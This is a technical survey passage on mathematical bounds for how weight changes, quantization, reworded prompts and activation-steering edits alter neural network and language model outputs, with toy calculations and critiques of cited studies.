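A change in an earlier layer has to pass through the layers above it. Let a be the vector that enters layer N, and let every weight in that layer move by at most ε. Each output of the layer then moves by at most ε‖a‖₁. An activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as ReLU, does not increase this. Each later layer can multiply the largest error by up to its row-sum norm (its largest row sum of absolute weights). Finally, the margin between classes i and j changes by at most ‖w_i − w_j‖₁ times the largest error in h. Together, this gives

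change in margin ≤ ε ‖a‖₁ × (product of the row-sum norms of the later layers below W) × ‖w_i − w_j‖₁.

We can test this on the earlier two-layer network. Its first layer multiplies the two coordinates by 4 and 0.5, and its second multiplies the results by 0.5 and 4, so the input (0.5, 0.2) gives h = (1, 0.4). The table shows how far every weight in one layer can move before the prediction might change.

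| Changed layer | Guaranteed limit on ε | True limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.107 | 0.190 |
| Second | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Last (W) | 0.428 | 0.428 |

The guarantee is too loose for the first layer because it assumes that both coordinates are multiplied by 4, so it ranks that layer as the most fragile when the second actually is.

If the weights change in every layer, the errors add up, and each layer's input may also be larger than before. Tsai and colleagues split the change at each layer into the error inherited from earlier layers and the new error from that layer's own weights, much as in the two-term bound. To find the largest possible input to each layer, they raise every weight by the maximum allowed amount, which works because their activations are never negative. In the first layer, the direction of each weight's change follows the sign of its input. For the toy network, the limit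 is 0.051 when all three layers change.

They also turned the bound into a training penalty, alongside a second penalty on the row and column sums of the weight matrices. They tested a four-layer network on MNIST against an attack that takes 200 gradient steps in weight space, keeping every weight within a set distance of its original value. The ordinary network was fragile, while the best network trained with both penalties had about twice the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size. With 2-bit quantization, it also lost about a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one. These results show that the bound is useful as a training penalty, but they do not measure how close it is to the real change in the margin.

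### Changing the input and the weights together

In a companion paper, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, let the input and the weights change at the same time. Suppose every input entry moves by at most ε_x and every weight in layer N, below the last layer, by at most ε. Write A for the product of the row-sum norms of the layers before N, and B for the product for those between N and W. Let ‖W_N‖ be the row-sum norm of layer N, and d the number of inputs to that layer. Then

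change in margin ≤ ‖w_i − w_j‖₁ B ( ε‖a‖₁ + ε_x A (‖W_N‖ + dε) ).

The inner bracket has the same structure as the two-term bound. The weight error acts on the original vector a, and the input error passes through the changed layer, whose norm can be as large as ‖W_N‖ + dε. This produces a term containing both ε and ε_x, so adding two separate guarantees would underestimate how far the output can move.

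In the last layer of the toy classifier, if each entry of h moves by at most 0.1 and each entry of W by at most ε, the margin shrinks by at most 4 × 0.1 + 2ε(1.4 + 0.2). This bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same for ε below 0.25, compared with 0.428 when h is fixed. The true limit when both move is about 0.286. The bound gives a lower limit because it allows for ‖h‖₁ growing to 1.6, but the most harmful move of h, to (0.9, 0.5), leaves it at 1.4.

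When every layer changes, the bound has two parts. One is the weight-only bound at the original input, and the other is the most that the changed network could amplify the input change.

The experiments used the same kind of four-layer MNIST network and an attack that changed images and weights together for 100 steps. Training against input changes alone did not protect the network against weight changes, and sometimes made it more vulnerable to them than an ordinary network. Training against weight changes alone did not protect it against input changes. Networks trained with a penalty from the joint bound, or with adversarial images plus a weight penalty, kept substantially more accuracy across the range of combined attacks. All of this evidence comes from small networks and one attack method, and a stronger attack might find more failures.

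### The smallest weight change that flips a prediction

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, put all the weights into one vector θ and measure its change by Euclidean length. Fix an input, and let L_θ be the Lipschitz constant of the map from θ to the logits. By the same √2 argument as for input changes, any weight change that flips a correct prediction must satisfy

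‖Δθ‖ ≥ margin / (√2 L_θ).

If only W changes, L_θ is the length of h. The toy classifier's prediction therefore does not change if the total length of the change to W is below 1.2 / (√2 × 1.077), or 0.788. This limit is also exact, because adding (−0.517, −0.207) to w_1 and (0.517, 0.207) to w_2 is a change of that length and produces a tie.

The paper also gives an exact formula for an earlier layer. If the layer's input is a, the smallest weight change that shifts its output by a vector m is m aᵀ/‖a‖², which has norm ‖m‖/‖a‖. If the layers above can be inverted near the current point, we can find m by working backwards from the desired logits. This gives the smallest change that produces those particular logits, but a smaller change to the same layer might flip the class by producing different ones.

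Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network with four classes. They trained one layer at a time to flip a prediction while penalizing the size of the change. No change that flipped the class was shorter than the formula's minimum. In the last two layers, the smallest successful changes had lengths of 0.110 and 0.112, compared with minimums of 0.104 and 0.105. The search was less efficient in the second layer, where the smallest successful change it found had a length of 0.654, compared with a minimum of 0.198.

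A second test compared the Lipschitz bound with measured changes in a ten-layer linear network. The measured changes were always above the bound, and the bound followed their trend from layer to layer. Evans and Tanner conclude that the bound came much closer to the exact single-layer changes than its worst-case growth with depth would suggest. The result is encouraging but depends partly on how they computed L_θ. They multiplied the matrices above the changed layer together before taking the norm, so the calculation accounted for directions that one layer stretches and the next shrinks. This is valid for a linear network, but in a network with ReLUs it can make L_θ too small. In the earlier network that computes |t|, the two matrices multiply to zero, although the output changes with t.

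The constant L_θ is harder to establish in large networks. The output involves products of weights from different layers, so its sensitivity to one layer grows with the weights in the others. As a result, a network with several layers has no finite L_θ over all possible weights. One can calculate the sensitivity at the current weights, but a guarantee needs a limit that holds all the way to the new ones. For Phi-2, a language model where the matrices being compressed had a full rank of 2,560, the Lipschitz calculation predicted unchanged outputs on the tested samples down to a rank of about 2,100. A local linear version of the exact formula predicted about 1,900, but Evans and Tanner describe this version as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a certificate.

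### Why bounds through many layers grow

Like the product bound on L_h, these bounds multiply layer norms, so they can grow exponentially with depth. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) make this objection to spectral bounds in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, since trained layers rarely have norms below 1. They studied hardware in which each artificial neuron is a physical part that can fail, and proved that even approximating the average error from random failures is NP-hard in general.

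Their alternative is a probabilistic bound for rare failures in wide, smooth networks. Suppose a network averages n inputs that all equal 1, and each input drops to zero with probability p. The output falls by p on average, with a variance of about p/n. If the network used only one of the inputs, the variance would be about p. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.001 for the average and 0.032 for the single input. A worst-case bound doesn't reflect this benefit of redundancy because it covers the case where every input fails at once. But the probabilistic calculation relies on a Taylor expansion, which can fail for ReLU networks.

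Part of the growth comes from how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. In the two-layer example, this can turn all four multipliers into √2, which reduces the product of the layer norms from 16 to 2. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) proved a bound on the effect of weight changes, and this bound stays the same under such rescaling. It is sharper than earlier bounds of this kind and also covers networks with skip connections, such as ResNets.

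Measured errors often grow much more slowly than the worst case. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving that a language model ran correctly, replaces some operations with lookup tables that introduce small errors. In GPT-2-small, each block multiplied an incoming error by about 1.05, or about 1.8 over all twelve blocks, and the errors measured at successive layers matched this growth rate to within 5%. However, these errors did not come from changed weights, and the factor of 1.05 was measured on text, not proven to hold as a limit for all inputs.

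Quantized models behave similarly, for reasons that norm-based bounds cannot account for. According to *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026), the error that each layer adds tends to oppose the error it inherits. If the inherited error has length 1 and the new one has length 0.5 in the opposite direction, the total has length 0.5, but a norm bound must allow for 1.5. Comparisons with randomly initialized models indicate that the error grows slowly largely because of the pretrained model itself, and not just because the weights stay close to their original values. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), the middle layers of smaller Qwen3 models repeatedly amplified the error, while those of larger models mostly preserved or slightly reduced it.

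### Tests on quantized language models

Researchers have had more success certifying changes to the last layer of a language model than changes to the whole network. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) give each last-layer weight its own limit on how much it can change, instead of a common ε. They multiply each limit by the largest value of the matching entry of h over a chosen set of inputs, then add up these products for each class. If the leading class's total plus the rival's total is below the margin for every rival, no combination of the allowed changes can alter the prediction on those inputs.

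Separate limits help with pruning. Setting both entries of the toy classifier's w_3 to zero changes each by 1, which is above the common limit of 0.428. But the total for class 3 is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4, which is less than its gap of 3.4 to class 1. No other weight changes, so the prediction stays the same.

For a GPT-2 output layer with two-valued weights, this method certified 50,623 weights whose signs could flip in any combination without changing a prediction on 23,735 text contexts. The guarantee still held when the attention cache (the model's saved keys and values for earlier tokens) was stored at 8 bits. With stronger cache compression, the hidden representation h moved more and some of the flips were no longer safe. The method certified a smaller set of 38,783 flips for all five cache formats tested.

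The method also worked on newer models, with statistical guarantees for new text. On OLMoE-1B-7B, it selected 27,550 weights that could change, about 0.03% of the roughly 100 million in the output layer. Tests on 8,192 new passages gave statistical upper bounds on the probability that some allowed combination of changes would alter a prediction. The bounds were 0.217% with an 8-bit cache and 0.260% with a 4-bit cache. But they cover changes only to the selected weights, whereas ordinary quantization changes nearly all the weights, including those in the layers below. Eamaz and Soltanalian point out that separate checks of each layer do not combine into a guarantee for a standard dense network, because changing one layer changes the inputs to the next.

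Working with the logits directly is one way to avoid multiplying layer norms. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) studies advice, such as how a rejected loan applicant could get approved, which may stop working once the model is quantized. It defines ε as the largest change that quantization makes to any logit within a set distance of the recommended input. If the original model's margin at that input is above 2ε, the advice still works. However, ε is hard to find because testing a sample of inputs can miss the largest change.

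The margin still helps explain which behaviours quantization alters. In *QuantiBias*, models kept refusing as their precision fell, but their open-ended answers became more biased. The proposed explanation is that models refuse by a wide margin but avoid volunteering stereotypes by only a narrow one. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, considered a deterministic bound through all the layers and rejected it as uninformative. Their calculation was only illustrative, because they had not established the layer norms or the initial errors for their models. Instead, they used the quantized model's margin as a statistical warning sign. On a calibration set, they found the smallest margin above which the upper confidence limit on the rate of disagreement between the quantized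 and original models was at most 5%. The quantized model handles decisions above that margin, and the original model handles the rest.

The tests covered eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and 2,500 decisions about whether to accept information extracted from patient records. With 8-bit rounding, between 99.8% and 100% of decisions were above the threshold. With simple 4-bit rounding, the share ranged from 0% to about 94%, and with NF4, a better 4-bit method, from 82.2% to 100%. Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, this guarantee applies to a population of similar cases, not to any single decision. It can also hide failures in a smaller group. For one model, the overall disagreement rate met the 5% target, but the quantized version's "reject" decisions above the threshold differed from the original's 17.4% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each type of decision fixed this,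 but the original version of that model then had to handle every "reject".

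## Reworded prompts: hidden-state distance and log-probability in language models

Quantization can change a model's answer to a fixed prompt. The answer can also change when the weights stay fixed and the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain it with a bound on the log-probability of the next token. The bound starts from the distance between the hidden states that two wordings produce, because the wordings themselves have no obvious numerical distance between them and may not contain the same number of tokens.

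### The first-order bound

Let h and h′ be the vectors that a model computes at some layer for two wordings, and let y be a possible next token, such as the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the log-probability of y with its tangent at h:

log p_y(h′) − log p_y(h) ≈ g · (h′ − h),

where g is the gradient of log p_y at h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖g‖ ‖h′ − h‖ in size. Liu and Chu therefore use

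|change in log p_y| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖h′ − h‖

as an upper bound. Backpropagation gives the gradient at every layer and subtraction gives the distance, so they can compute both factors layer by layer.

The result is only approximate because the Taylor step drops a remainder, although the Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact. It fails as a bound in the toy classifier. At (1, 0.4) the gradient of log p_1 has length 0.677, and the move to (0.8, 0.6) has length 0.283, which gives a limit of 0.192, but the log-probability falls by 0.254. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

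At the last hidden representation, the remainder has a simple form. It is minus the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old:

log p_y(h′) − log p_y(h) = g · (h′ − h) − Σ_j p_j log(p_j / p′_j).

For the toy move, this is −0.191 − 0.063 = −0.254. Since the divergence is never negative, the tangent estimate of the new log-probability is always too high. The first-order bound can therefore fail when a token becomes less likely, but not when it becomes more likely. At earlier layers, the remainder can have either sign.

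### An exact bound at the last layer

The gradient at the last hidden representation is the token's own row of W minus the probability-weighted mean of all the rows:

g = w_y − Σ_j p_j w_j = Σ_j p_j (w_y − w_j).

The second form is a weighted average of row differences, so it cannot be longer than the longest of them. This holds at every point on the straight line from h to h′, and the total change is the average gradient along that line multiplied by the move. Therefore

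|change in log p_y| ≤ max over j of ‖w_y − w_j‖ × ‖h′ − h‖,

for a move of any size. In the toy example the longest difference is between w_1 and w_3, at 3.162, and the bound is 3.162 × 0.283 = 0.894, about three and a half times the true change.

The bound is loose because it allows for class 3 having all the probability, when it never has more than 3%. We can tighten it in two ways. First, the term for j = y in the average is zero, so the gradient is at most 1 − p_y times the longest difference, which helps if p_y is known to stay high. Second, we can keep the measured gradient and bound the remainder, whose size is a KL divergence. The section on changed weights showed that this divergence is at most ¼‖W(h′ − h)‖², and that limit is 0.08 here.

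| Limit on the change in log p_1 | Value | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length × distance | 0.192 | No |
| Gradient length × distance + ¼‖W(h′ − h)‖² | 0.272 | Yes |
| Longest row difference × distance, given p_1 ≥ 0.581 throughout | 0.374 | Yes |
| Longest row difference × distance | 0.894 | Yes |
| True change | 0.254 | |

As with the basic bound, h is the vector after any final normalization layer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) describes the two common kinds. RMSNorm rescales a vector with d entries to length √d and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned offset at the end. We can absorb the gains into the columns of W, and the offset cancels when we subtract one vector from another.

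A distance measured before this layer needs an extra factor in the bound. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) shows that normalization multiplies distances by at most 2√d/r if both vectors have length at least r (for LayerNorm, after subtracting the mean). The 2 can be dropped, because shrinking both vectors to length r projects them onto a ball of radius r, which never moves them further apart, and rescaling from r to √d then multiplies the distance by √d/r. For d = 4,096, the factor is at most 0.5 if the vectors have length at least 128, and at most 4 if they have length at least 16. Without a lower limit on their length, there is no finite factor.

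### Do language models push equivalent prompts apart?

Liu and Chu tested three models each from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen1.5 series and two from Llama-3.2. All eleven are small, with at most 4 billion parameters. They drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put every question into 12 templates from earlier research. For example, one template lists the question and options and ends with "Answer:", and another first tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. They also drew 500 open-ended instructions from a fifth dataset, Alpaca.

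On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the distance between same-meaning prompts in Llama-3.2-3B grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10, where images of the same class moved closer together over the first three of its four stages. They conclude that language models spread apart inputs that a classifier would cluster, and that this explains why wording matters so much.

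The comparison is seriously flawed because Liu and Chu rescaled the image features to length 1 before measuring distances but used the language models' raw hidden states, whose lengths they did not report. In most current models, each block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so hidden states tend to get longer with depth. Xiang found that in an untrained Pythia-160m, their length grew roughly as the square root of the layer number, or about 3.3-fold from layer 1 to layer 11. If the hidden states of two prompts triple in length and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also triples. A distance of 70 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between vectors of length 200, but 89 degrees between vectors of length 50. Growth in length could therefore account for some or even most of the increase in distance, but the published measurements are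 not enough to determine how much.

The product of gradient and distance is less affected by this problem, because if hidden states double in length and the later layers compensate, the distance doubles and the gradient halves. The appendix shows the distance dropping suddenly at some layers of the GPT-2 models and the two larger Pythia models while the gradient jumps, probably because the scale changes there.

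The log-probability changes by the same amount whichever layer we use to bound it, so a product that rises in later layers does not show that those layers create the sensitivity. If the product were a valid bound at every layer, the smallest value would be the tightest bound, and the larger values at later layers would be looser bounds on the same change.

There is also a simple explanation for why the distance starts near zero. The notation has one vector per prompt at each layer, apparently the one at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. Templates that end in the same token have the same embedding at this position, so the distance starts at zero and can only grow as the layers add information from the preceding text. This would happen in any model that uses the text before the last token. Showing dispersal would also require comparing prompts with different questions,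 since clustering means that equivalent prompts are closer together than unrelated ones. Even the image classifier's distances rose again in its last stage.

### A large bound with a small change

Liu and Chu mostly say, correctly, that the bound does not force the change to zero. Elsewhere they treat a higher bound as evidence of higher sensitivity, which does not follow, because the bound limits only how large the change can be.

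Liu and Chu's appendix has a counterexample. They tracked the log-probabilities of the correct letter, an incorrect letter and a random digit. The bound was higher for digits than for letters, but the digits' log-probabilities changed much less. The formula for g suggests why the bound was higher, at least at the last layer. A digit is an unlikely answer to a multiple-choice question, so 1 − p_y is close to one and the gradient is large. Liu and Chu attribute the small changes to the digits' low probabilities. That would explain small changes in probability but not in log-probability, which can easily change by several units for an unlikely token.

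They also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often rewording changes whether the model is right. For each question, it takes the share of template pairs where the model is right with one template and wrong with the other, then averages these shares over all questions. If the model is right with 9 of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs differ, a share of 0.41. Within each model series, models with a higher average bound across layers tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore.

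This is weak evidence, because each series contains only two or three models. A line through the two Llama models fits perfectly whatever the data. If each of the four trends were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise by chance one time in sixteen. Models in a series also differ in size and accuracy, which could affect both quantities.

Some of the sensitivity may be reasonable. Three of the templates tell the model to reply with A, B, C or D, while several others end right after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation. In nine of the eleven models, an analysis of variance found that the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. However, a template can raise every logit by the same amount without changing any probability, so variation in a raw logit can overstate the effect on the output.

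### Which edits move the hidden state most

Liu and Chu also made controlled edits to a single prompt and measured how far the hidden state moved. For typing errors, they replaced, dropped, added or swapped characters in one to three words. For surface errors, they changed spacing, punctuation or the case of a letter. For paraphrases, they used GPT-5.4 to replace one to three words with equivalents. In most combinations of model and dataset, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by surface errors and then paraphrases. The proposed reason is that a misspelled word breaks into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged.

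In every model, moving the instruction about how to answer from the end of the template to the beginning had a larger effect than slightly rewording it. The effect of replacing a word with a synonym depended on the word's position. In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama-3.2 models, replacements in the second half of the template moved the hidden state further than those in the first half, while the reverse was true in Qwen1.5-4B. The older series did not change in this way as model size increased.

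The main text reports that misaligning tokens, by adding or reordering them, moves the hidden state more than replacing words does. The appendix reports the opposite for every model and dataset, so this comparison is unusable as published.

All these results concern distances in the hidden state. Showing that typing errors change answers more than paraphrases do would require comparing the outputs.

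### Setting the distance to zero

In their most direct test, Liu and Chu ran one wording of a prompt through the model up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the other wording's, and ran the remaining layers. They then compared the log-probability of the correct answer with its log-probability in an ordinary run on the other wording. The table shows the average difference for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge.

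| Layer of the replacement | Difference in log-probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| One quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in all eleven models on all four multiple-choice datasets, and shrank more when the replacement came later. This shows that the replaced vector carries much of the difference between two wordings. Liu and Chu also take it as confirmation that the distance causes the sensitivity, but replacing the vector changes its content along with the distance, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

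The bound does not account for the differences that remain after the replacement. Replacing the vector makes h′ − h zero at that layer, so the bound and the Taylor remainder are both zero. If the output depended only on that vector, the two runs would agree exactly. They still differ by 0.73 or more, presumably because the later layers also use the hidden states at the other tokens, which still come from the original wording. A first-order bound at an intermediate layer therefore has to sum over every position, with a gradient and a distance for each, and wordings of different lengths have no natural pairing of positions. The final position alone determines the next token only after the last attention layer.

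### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

An exact bound at an earlier layer also requires a Lipschitz constant for the layers above it, which include attention. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens. The softmax that sets the weights has a Lipschitz constant of ½, but the score for a pair of tokens is a product of their vectors, so a small change in one vector can change the score in proportion to the length of the other.

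*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The argument works with tokens that are single numbers. Take three tokens, 0, R and −R, and let the score for each pair be their product. The first token has a score of zero with every token, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their mean, 0. The slope of that output with respect to the first token is the variance of the three numbers plus ⅓, or 2R²/3 + ⅓, which grows without limit as R grows. It equals 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to 5.8.

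If no token can be longer than some R, the slope is limited and attention has a finite constant again. *Memory Limitations* argues that this is a mild restriction: as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, the set of possible inputs is finite in practice and therefore bounded. Castin and colleagues give a more useful reason, which is that the normalization layer before attention fixes R through its learned parameters. For a single attention head in which tokens see only earlier tokens and themselves, they proved that the constant is at most

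√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)^½,

where n is the number of tokens, A is the matrix that produces the scores, and V is the matrix applied to the averaged vectors.

The constant is finite but large. Castin and colleagues' estimates imply that ‖A‖R² is at least of order 100 in trained GPT-2 and BERT models. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 100 tokens, the bound for one head is about 1,740. Multiplying twelve such bounds, one per layer, gives about 10³⁹. The normalization layers add further factors, which are finite only if the lengths of the vectors entering them stay above some positive minimum.

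For ordinary attention, in which tokens can also attend to later ones, Castin and colleagues showed that the growth with √n is unavoidable in the worst case at realistic lengths. They also measured local constants on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. These mostly grew as n^¼, so doubling the text raised them by about 19%, rather than the 41% that √n growth would give. In pretrained GPT-2, however, they could grow faster than √n, apparently because the token vectors in longer passages had larger norms. Yudin and colleagues used the actual attention weights to obtain a tighter local bound, which was below earlier bounds on average on a large Vision Transformer.

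Another option is to change the architecture. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in the attention score with a negative squared distance. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs of a given length n, though their bound on it grows slightly faster than √n. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses a version of attention with a constant of 1 as long as its inputs have unit norm. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

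### When the difference between prompts fades

Liu and Chu compare two prompts at the point where the answer begins. Xiang studies what happens to the difference as more text follows. In this setup, the same t tokens follow both prompts, so any remaining difference between the hidden states must come from the prompts. If the longer prompt has P tokens and the model has L layers, the theorem states that

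‖h′ − h‖ ≤ C P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

at the last layer, before the final normalization. The constant C depends on the weights but not on t or P. The right-hand side eventually goes to zero, and so does the difference between the next-token probabilities.

In the proof, normalization keeps the attention scores within fixed limits, so no token can receive more than a fixed multiple of an equal share of attention. The prompt's total share must therefore fall roughly as 1/t as the text grows. The prompt also has an indirect influence, because later tokens take in information from it and pass it on. Each layer after the first adds at most one factor of the logarithm through this indirect influence.

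The theorem covers transformers that normalize the input of each block and use softmax attention over the whole preceding text. It also requires the vectors entering the normalization layers to have length at least r, except for the token embeddings in the first block. Xiang checked this length condition on sample texts but did not prove it for all inputs. The theorem does not cover models that attend only to a sliding window, because the number of visible tokens stops growing.

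This does not conflict with Liu and Chu's results. They found that the distance grows from layer to layer at one position, while Xiang proved that it shrinks from token to token at a fixed layer. A prompt can have a large effect on the first word of an answer and almost none on the thousandth, if the words in between are the same.

The theorem's constant is too large to give a useful numerical guarantee for trained models. The bound is informative only when t is far above P times e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that a token assigns. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, e^Δ is typically over 10 million, so a 25-token prompt would need far more than 250 million tokens of further text, while the experiments used about 2,000 at most.

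Measured forgetting is much faster than this guarantee, though slower than 1/t. Beyond the first layers of trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference fell approximately as t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference at the 1,024th token is 8% of what it was at the 16th. These figures describe the part of the difference that doesn't depend on the text that follows, and the full distance shrinks somewhat more slowly. The difference faded at about the same rate for two unrelated sentences as for two sentences that differed in one word, although the unrelated pair can start much further apart.

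Xiang also tested the role of dilution by increasing the attention scores of prompt tokens as the text grew. This reduced α from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer of trained Pythia-160m and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 16%. Applying the same boost to a stretch of the later text reduced α only to 0.53.

All of this assumes that the same text follows both prompts. When a model writes freely, a different first word can change the second, so the prompt's influence continues through the generated text. In a small test, a simple classifier given only a short window of generated text from 512 tokens after the prompt still identified the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, but it could no longer distinguish paraphrases. But the theorem does not limit how far two freely generated answers can diverge after a rewording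 changes an early token.

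## Editing hidden states on purpose: bounds for activation steering

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its hidden state as it generates text. One common method collects hidden states for two sets of example texts, such as polite and rude replies, and uses the difference between their averages as the vector. The weights stay fixed, and we know the change in the hidden state exactly because we chose it. We can then use a bound on the change in output to keep side effects within a set limit. Steering papers usually state this limit as a KL divergence, which is convenient to sum over the tokens of a text.

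### The KL cost of an edit

Let A(z) = log Σ_k exp(z_k), the log-sum-exp function. Since log p_j = z_j − A(z), the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(p‖p′) = A(z′) − A(z) − p · (z′ − z).

The gradient of A at z is p, so the right-hand side is the height of A at z′ above its tangent at z. The gap between a convex function and its tangent is called a Bregman divergence, and it depends on how sharply the function curves. The second derivatives of A form the softmax Jacobian J, so the limit of ½ on its norm again gives the bound from the section on changed weights,

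KL(p‖p′) ≤ ¼ ‖z′ − z‖²

for an edit of any size. The cause of the change in the logits does not matter, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved a version for two different models, with ½ in place of ¼.

For a small edit, we can use the curvature at the starting point instead of the largest possible curvature. The divergence is then approximately half the variance of the logit change under p. If the edit is to the last hidden representation, this equals

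½ (h′ − h)ᵀ F (h′ − h), where F = Σ_j p_j (w_j − w̄)(w_j − w̄)ᵀ

and w̄ = Σ_j p_j w_j. F is the covariance of the rows of W, weighted by the current probabilities, and is also the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to h. At the toy classifier's starting point, its rows are (0.851, −0.603) and (−0.603, 0.746).

| Quantity | Move to (0.8, 0.6) | Move to (1.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL(p‖p′) | 0.063 | 0.006 |
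| Second-order value | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| ¼ ‖W(h′ − h)‖² | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| ¼ ‖W‖² ‖h′ − h‖² | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The second-order value is too low for one move and too high for the other, so it is not a bound. The true bounds hold for both moves, but they are about twenty times too large for the second move, as is the basic bound.

With a large vocabulary, the range R of the logit changes again gives a much tighter bound. The variance of these changes is at most R²/4, so the divergence is at most R²/8, which never exceeds ¼‖z′ − z‖². In the earlier Llama-3.2 example, where each logit moves by at most 0.1, the Euclidean bound can be as high as 321, while the range bound is at most 0.005.

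### Setting the strength of a steering vector

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) used the KL bound to choose the steering strength γ in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*. They wanted to shorten chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For 50 problems, they paired the model's own long solution with a concise one from GPT-4o. The steering vector v is the average difference between the hidden states at the ends of the two solutions, at one intermediate layer. They added γv at that layer for every token the model generated.

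The layers above the edit are not linear, so the derivation needs a smoothness assumption. Take v to have length 1, and let a be the rate at which the logits start to move along v. Assume that the Jacobian of the layers above changes by at most Lt after a move of length t. The logits then move by at most γa + ½Lγ², so

KL(p‖p′) ≤ ¼ (γa + ½Lγ²)².

Azizi and colleagues set a limit of ε = 0.001 on this divergence. They drop the highest-order term, solve a cubic equation for γ and apply a safety factor to the result. But the bound is a perfect square, so we can solve for the largest allowed strength directly:

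γ = (√(a² + 4L√ε) − a) / L.

With a = L = 1, this gives 0.0614, and their procedure gives 0.0604. If L is zero, the limit is 2√ε/a. In the toy classifier, the steps after h are linear apart from softmax, and a = 2 along the direction (−1, 1). A budget of 0.08 therefore allows an edit of length 0.283, which is exactly the move to (0.8, 0.6).

The table shows the results on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

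| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.8% | 89.0% | 3,984 | 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 89.2% | 89.2% | 3,554 | 2,353 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 4,508 | 2,222 |

In tests of a range of strengths on the 7B model, accuracy began to fall near the calculated γ. This suggests that the rule gives a sensible strength, but it doesn't test the bound, which limits KL divergence, not accuracy.

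The rule does not guarantee the limit in practice, because Azizi and colleagues estimate its constants from 50 hidden states. They use the median for a, so about half of those states are more sensitive than the rule assumes. If L is negligible, a state with twice the median sensitivity has a bound of four times the budget. The derivation also covers an edit at only one token, but the method edits every generated token. Attention in the layers above the edit uses the altered states of earlier tokens, which can move the logits further.

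### Finding the direction with the fewest side effects

The Fisher matrix can also help choose the direction of an edit. Suppose a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, uses the second coordinate of the toy representation to detect a concept, and we want to raise that coordinate by 0.2. The shortest edit, (0, 0.2), gives a KL divergence of 0.016. The longer edit (0.142, 0.2) changes the probe's score by the same amount but gives a divergence of only 0.0055. It raises the logits of classes 1 and 2 together, so their relative probabilities change less.

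This edit minimizes the second-order cost for a given change ρ in the probe's score. If β is the probe's direction, the edit is ρF⁻¹β / (βᵀF⁻¹β). It is a multiple of β only if β is an eigenvector of F, as it always is when F is a multiple of the identity.

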